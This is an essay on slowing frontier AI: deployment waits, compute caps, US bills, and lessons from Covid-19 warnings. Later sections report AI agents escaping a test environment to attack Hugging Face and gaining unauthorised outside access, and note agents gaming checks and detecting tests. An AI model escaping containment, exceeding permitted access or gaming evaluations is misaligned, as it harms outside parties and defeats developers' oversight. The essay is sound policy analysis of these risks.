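The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept the wait in place while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and find that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days.

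Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a total delay of 84 days from six more generations of models with a 14-day wait for each, assuming nothing progresses during the waits. Gould and Bostock's result is less than half of that because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström considers even 84 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop.

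Unlike infections during a circuit-breaker lockdown, AI capability does not shrink during a pause. A single complete pause can therefore delay a dangerous capability by at most about as long as the pause lasts, and a partial pause by less.

Longer delays require measures that affect research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that capping capability research at 15 percent of each company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-accelerating phase of AI progress by a year. The remaining computing power would go to customers, safety research and similar uses. According to *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), a cap slows progress immediately and a waiting period has more effect later, so the two would work best together.

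A waiting period also suits governments that are unsure about the risk, because keeping new models out of research does little to slow it if they would not have sped it up much. The measure slows research substantially mainly if AI is accelerating its own development, which is when a slowdown is most useful.

Two or three days is therefore a fair measure of how little Anthropic's delay slows AI, but the delay might also allow time for better security. If that security prevents the theft of the next model's weights, it prevents a loss that nobody could reverse. Six weeks may or may not be long enough to achieve this.

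### What a pause costs

Amodei argues that stopping AI altogether is "both infeasible and undesirable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he gives the benefits of AI as one reason, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. For such patients, the harm from any delay to medical research may be irreversible. But a pause that delays dangerous capabilities by only three days probably delays useful ones by about as long. Anthropic's pause on releases may be worse for users, because it keeps finished models from them.

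A company can also do more safety research without slowing capability research, by taking computing power from its customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares these choices in an economic model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving customers' computing power into safety research early cuts it to 51 percent, and if the chance is 25 percent, the same move cuts it to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by at most one more percentage point. This supports the argument that the benefit comes from the safety work and that a pause achieves little by itself. However, Gan assumed both the starting probabilities and the rate at which safety research reduces the danger.

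Amodei's other main reason for not stopping is the competition. He calls six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a less careful rival overtakes Anthropic, the company's restraint may have achieved nothing. According to an account by Fudan University, Anthropic had earlier made a similar argument, that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a pause by all the leading ones. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that Anthropic's call for a joint slowdown was genuine. Anthropic's later delay is some evidence that it was, but the sacrifice was modest and cannot show what the company would do if more were at stake.

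The United States as a whole has more room to slow down than a single company does. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American companies halted, Chinese ones would need about a year to catch up, longer than the current lead, because they would have no new American models to distil or discoveries to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts more weight on computing power, since the United States has about nine times as much as China. These arguments support a national measure covering every American company more strongly than they support one company slowing down alone.

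Once a measure is withdrawn, a rush of AI development could use up the time it gained. The AI Futures Project warns that an international agreement might keep much computing power from being used for capability research, and that progress could be very fast if the agreement collapsed. OpenAI's recent gains in pretraining may be a mild example, if they came from applying two years of delayed research at once. To avoid a rebound like the one after Wales's firebreak lockdown, a government could raise a cap on computing power in steps and check the effects of each, as England did when it eased its restrictions in 2021.

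wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite fear, that investors would lose confidence during a pause and progress might not restart for a long time. The pauses of 2026 were too short to test this. It is a reason to announce in advance what would end a pause, so that investors know it is not a ban.

### Why practise

The AI Futures Project's forecasters disagree about whether slowing AI development aggressively would already be worthwhile, but they all favour trying moderate slowing now. They expect early attempts to set a precedent and to teach institutions how to slow development competently later. Lifland values Anthropic's 14-day wait partly for this reason.

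OpenAI's experience provides some support for this. After the September pause, the company repaired the gap that the agent had used and also changed how it trained models. Officials could likewise learn from a pause whether auditors can distinguish safety work from capability research, and how long a company takes to stop a run safely. It is better to find weaknesses in these procedures when a mistake causes a few days' delay than during an emergency.

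But neither company has had to stop for months, let outsiders decide when to restart, or prove to a rival that it had slowed down, so their experience doesn't show how to do these things. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

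### Three proposals in Congress

A law could make slowing down more predictable. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in the US Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

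The power to block models is the closest thing to an emergency brake in all three, but its effect depends on whether a model can be released while officials are still deciding. A model that needs approval, as under the MONITOR Act, stays off the market until they decide, but if the government has to step in to block a model, it can be released before officials act. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had not released the models involved. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing the danger.

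Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months, long enough for AI time horizons to grow about 23-fold at their recent pace. A regulator needs time to hire staff and write standards, but some measures could start sooner. The AI Futures Project describes a simple stopgap in which the government requires companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. It thinks the government could impose measures to slow AI with little preparation, though more preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

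Expiry dates matter more for limits on growth and orders to block a model than for the regulator, because those limits and orders are what can do harm if the danger turns out to be small. The time to expiry should run from the day a limit takes effect. A limit that started 18 months after a law passed and expired two years after it passed would last only six months. Emergency orders could lapse after two months unless officials renewed them, as Hallett recommends for urgent health regulations. A company might then withhold its test results and wait for the order to lapse, so the order should stay in force until the company hands over the results.

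## Why warnings do not always lead to action

A government with the power to block a dangerous AI model may still not act in time. British ministers already had emergency laws in February 2020 but waited to use them. Victoria Krakovna thought the events of spring 2020 previewed how institutions would respond to AI, and later events offer some evidence on whether she was right.

### Krakovna's comparison

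*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) is about a scenario in which AI transforms the world gradually. The researcher Paul Christiano had defined slow takeoff as a world in which economic output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. World output currently takes more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards.

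A slow AI takeoff may be safer than a sudden one because it gives people time to learn from the problems of weaker systems, act on warning signs, and agree that the danger is serious before it becomes unmanageable. Krakovna argues that Covid-19 offered all these opportunities and that most institutions wasted them.

Governments' earlier experience was with SARS, a related coronavirus that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003. Some of the lessons they learned did not fit a virus that people without symptoms could pass on. Krakovna also calls the new virus more virulent, which is doubtful, since SARS killed about one in ten known patients. Experience with weaker AI systems could mislead people in a similar way if stronger ones fail differently.

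Western governments had at least a month's warning from China, during which they could have bought protective equipment and expanded testing. Most did not, although these steps were cheap and experts had predicted such an outbreak for years. Krakovna expects institutions to do worse with a less tangible danger.

Agreement that the virus was dangerous also came late. In March 2020 people were still calling it "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical. With AI, Krakovna thinks consensus may never come, because after each advance people tend to decide that it was not real AI. Unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may therefore be little safer than a fast one.

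In a later comment, Krakovna added examples from the Alpha and Omicron variants. Britain delayed a lockdown against Alpha because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas". On 16 December 2020, Johnson called doing so "frankly inhuman". Three days later he banned households in London and much of the south-east from mixing at Christmas, and on 4 January he announced a national lockdown. Britain and Canada banned travellers from southern Africa when Omicron was already spreading in both countries. Scottish officials traced one cluster of Omicron cases to a private event on 20 November 2021, six days before the British ban.

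Krakovna thought that governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus, and hoped that smaller AI disasters might give institutions similar practice. Less encouragingly, the UK inquiry criticised Britain's light restrictions against Omicron.

### How far the comparison holds

Other AI researchers challenged the comparison when Krakovna published it. One objection was that the problems of AI may change less over time than those of a pandemic. For example, an AI system rewarded for points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners learned to circle and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race. If powerful systems go wrong for the same reason, developers can study the fault while it is harmless. The pandemic, by contrast, brought unfamiliar problems, such as a mask shortage that no country could solve by importing from an unaffected one.

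Krakovna replied that anyone planning for a global respiratory pandemic could have predicted the shortage. Others thought it very odd to expect fewer surprises from AI, which has no precedent, than from a virus. Events up to 2026 partly support both sides. AI agents still game the checks on their work, much as the boat did. But recent models can often detect that they are being tested, which the boat could not, so tests may no longer reveal the fault to developers.

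The same critics noted that most governments took about two months to act in 2020, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for the virus but would be quick enough for AI if the important decisions stretch over years. Developers can also choose not to build a dangerous system, whereas the virus was already spreading in January 2020. On this view, the right comparison is with what governments did before 2020 to prevent pandemics, such as making laboratories safer.

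In some ways, AI risks look harder to act on than a pandemic. Unlike a virus, a capable AI system might plan, hide what it can do, or win over people who profit from it. Before Covid-19, societies had also lived through epidemics, understood roughly how infection works, and had simple countermeasures such as masks and closed borders. But Covid-19 never threatened the power of states, and some governments gained powers from it. Leaders who believed that AI could take power from them might respond more forcefully.

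### Soares on warning shots

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an event that does limited harm but shows that something much worse is possible. Many people who worry about AI expect governments to take the risk seriously after one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that a warning shot would probably change little.

Soares had told colleagues in early 2021 to treat the pandemic as a practice run. The test was whether they could get governments to restrict gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a pathogen more dangerous to study it. This should have been much easier than restricting AI. Governments often pay for the research, few people have a stake in it, and a pandemic had just killed millions. By Soares's account, the effort achieved "approximately nothing". He saw no reason to expect governments to respond better to a warning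 about AI, where the commercial pressure to continue is enormous and the danger is more abstract.

One reply to Soares was that a single failure does not show that governments are hopeless. Governments tightened airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and they helped fix computers that could not handle dates after 1999. The United States paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it tracks asteroids that might hit Earth. Soares's defenders answered that AI is a harder problem than any of these, so it is a bad sign that governments did worse than in the past on the pandemic, which was an easier problem than AI.

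In all the successful cases, officials knew roughly what to do, and no large industry stood to lose much if they did it. Neither is true of restricting frontier AI, so these cases show that governments can respond to warnings but give little indication of how they would respond to warnings about AI.

The result of Soares's own test has also changed. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until there was a new policy. That was more than "approximately nothing", but it came five years after the pandemic began, under a president who favoured the theory that the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory. People with experience of policy campaigns had told Soares that major reforms normally take six to ten years and many failed attempts. If AI time horizons keep doubling every four months, they will double 18 times in six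 years. Soares may therefore still be right that governments respond too late, even if he was wrong about whether they respond.

### Whether SARS made places quicker

SARS infected about 8,100 people in 2003 and killed 774, mostly in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Canada and Singapore. If institutions learn to act on warnings, those places should have responded to COVID-19 sooner than others in 2020.

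Some governments that had dealt with SARS acted early on the warnings about Covid-19. Taiwan had set up a central command for epidemics after SARS, and on 31 December 2019, the day WHO noticed Wuhan's public statement about pneumonia cases, Taiwanese officials began boarding flights from the city to check passengers. Taiwan recorded seven deaths from Covid-19 by the end of 2020. Singapore started screening travellers from Wuhan on 3 January, and Hong Kong activated its emergency plan the next day. *Combating the COVID-19 Pandemic: The Role of the SARS Imprint* (Ru, Yang and Zou, 2021) compared countries statistically and found that those with SARS cases in 2003 responded sooner.

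Canada created a national public health agency in response to SARS, which killed 44 people in the Toronto area. In 2006, a commission led by the judge Archie Campbell concluded that health authorities should take precautions without waiting for scientific certainty. Yet the Auditor General found in 2021 that the agency had rated the risk from Covid-19 as low until the middle of March 2020, because its method did not account for how the threat might grow.

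Mainland China suffered the most from SARS and afterwards built a system for hospitals to report unusual infections directly to Beijing. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that local officials in Wuhan had kept early cases out of this system. By contrast, New Zealand and Australia acted early with almost no experience of SARS.

Past experience was therefore neither necessary nor enough. It seems to have helped, although Taiwan and Hong Kong also had more reason to be frightened in January because they are close to mainland China. Taiwan's officials had the advantage of a plan they could start on the first day, before people agreed that there was an emergency. Singapore shows the limit that Krakovna described. SARS patients mostly infected others once they were visibly ill, and until early April 2020 Singapore told healthy people not to wear masks.

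### What governments did with the recommendations

Britain's inquiry has produced detailed recommendations, and the government tracks its progress on a public dashboard, which the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) introduces. The original dashboard listed each recommendation as either open or closed. The user guide, the UK government's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Implementation Dashboard* (2025), defines "open" as work under way and "closed" as fully implemented, so a recommendation that ministers had rejected fitted neither definition. The Cabinet Office redesigned the dashboard in November 2026.

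In September 2026, Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice UK's *Why we’ve launched the Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker* rated progress on the inquiry's first 36 recommendations. It judged that 11 were on track, 13 had seen moderate progress, six had seen little, and ministers had rejected the other six. The group is campaigning for faster reform and has no reason to flatter ministers, so its finding of at least moderate progress on two-thirds of the recommendations is fairly good evidence that the inquiry has changed something.

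Earlier inquiries appear to have achieved less. Over three decades, about 30 inquiries into British healthcare scandals made more than 1,400 recommendations, and researchers found evidence that about 300 had led to action, according to Care Rights UK's *Covid Inquiry Recommendations Tracker*. The true number may be higher, since some changes leave no record researchers would find.

Marking a recommendation as closed or delivered also does not always mean that the work is finished. The Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025) marked the first recommendation, for a simpler structure of emergency planning, as closed within a year of the inquiry's report. In July 2026 the Scottish Government counted six of its nine recommendations from the same report as delivered. One of the six was for a better approach to risk assessment. The government had finished reviewing its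 methods, but the new assessment is not due until late 2027.

Ministers can agree with a recommendation and still change it. Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* reports that the government welcomed the inquiry's ideas for a UK-wide emergency strategy, then folded them into its own broader resilience strategy. The inquiry has little power to object. Under the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations*, an institution that does not respond within six months is sent a series of letters, the third of which expresses disappointment and is made public. Governments must also publish progress reports every May and November. These may matter more, because journalists and families can compare each report with the last.

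International reform has been slower. In May 2025 WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement to improve how countries prevent and respond to pandemics, but none can sign or ratify it until an annex on sharing pathogens is finished (WHO, 2026). Under the annex, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous new pathogens, and would share in the vaccines, tests and drugs that others make from them. Developing countries want legally binding contracts signed when the material is accessed, according to *WHA79* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026). They have good reason, since rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines.

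Negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline to finish an annex to the Pandemic Agreement and now aim for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect, so it will not apply until at least seven years after the pandemic began.

Countries have amended the International Health Regulations, and the changes have bound most of them since September 2025. The amendments add a "pandemic emergency", a higher alarm than the one WHO's committee could not agree on in January 2020. They do not add the lower, intermediate alarm that several committee members had wanted. Governments found it easier to agree on this higher alarm than on a way to act before they were sure of a disaster.

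### After the escapes of 2026

AI has now had its own warning shots. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a test environment and into Hugging Face (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). In another incident that summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. OpenAI paused part of its training within weeks, but governments took longer to respond.

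The European Union had the strongest legal tools. Its AI Act had set rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's AI Office first reviewed documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed and found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It then sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed the requests on 14 October.

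Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could start that month or slip into January, and could end in fines of up to 3 percent of yearly turnover. Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers question whether the law applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during the companies' own tests. If their doubts are correct, the exemption covers the stage at which both warnings occurred.

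Other responses were not legally binding. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

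On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also set up a Cabinet committee on AI, but indicated that international principles should come before the British AI bill that a parliamentary committee had requested in September.

| Response | Days after OpenAI found the attack | Legal force |
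|---|---|---|
| EU requests for information become public | 86 | Backed by fines, if the AI Act applies |
| Paris Call | 112 | None |
| UN Secretary-General's appeal | 126 | None |
| British Prime Minister's appeal | 133 | None |

The last three were also reactions to AI progress in general, so the incidents may not have prompted them. In 2020, Britain locked down 83 days after WHO's first notice of the outbreak. The EU's publicly known questions came about as long after the attack.

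Relative to the speed of growth, though, the EU responded much faster than Britain. At four months per doubling, 86 days is about 0.7 of a doubling, whereas infections in Britain doubled many times between the first confirmed cases and the lockdown. This partly supports the critics who thought AI would leave institutions enough time. But asking questions does not reduce the risk, and on the same schedule a binding decision could easily be several doublings away.

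The EU could respond to the incident with more than an appeal because, like Taiwan, it had already passed a law. Britain had one of the most experienced AI testing bodies in the world, but no comparable law for it to enforce.

### Why AI warnings are harder to act on

In 2020 pubs and airlines opposed restrictions, but nobody wanted the virus to spread. AI has defenders because it is useful: businesses depend on it, investors have money in it, patients hope it will lead to new drugs, and ministers want the economic growth. Many of these people have good reasons, and they can organise before any disaster. Its future victims would struggle to do so because they do not know who they are. Governments took five years to pause funding for a kind of biological research that few voters would miss, so they can expect much more resistance to restricting AI, which has more than a billion users.

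Acting alone also brought a country more benefit in the pandemic than it may bring an AI company. When New Zealand closed its border, it bore the cost but kept nearly all the benefit. Suppose that delaying an AI model costs the company 10 units and prevents 30 units of harm. The company might avoid only 3 units itself, because most of the harm would fall on others. It would then lose 7 units by delaying, even though the world would be 20 units better off, and a rival could take its customers in the meantime. A law that made the company pay for half of the harm would make the delay worthwhile, since the company would then avoid 15 units. Governments face a similar problem with one another if they think of AI as a race.

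Private companies also hold the evidence about AI risks and control the systems. Public laboratories and hospitals collected much of the data on Covid-19, and governments could order more tests. Regulators learn about an AI system's escape inside a company mainly if the company tells them. Unless a law defines reportable incidents, the company can decide which incidents to report.

A company that reports an incident honestly may end up worse off than one that stays silent. The EU's first cases would be against two companies that disclosed what their agents had done, while a company that kept quiet about a similar escape would face no questions. Something similar happened to South Africa in November 2021, when its scientists quickly told the world about Omicron and other countries responded by banning its travellers. Developing countries are demanding contracts in the pandemic annex because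 they too worry that whoever shares a warning will be punished for it.

Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days, but this protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar scheme for AI could protect a company that reports an agent looking for ways out of its test environment, but still hold the company liable if the agent gets out and attacks somebody.
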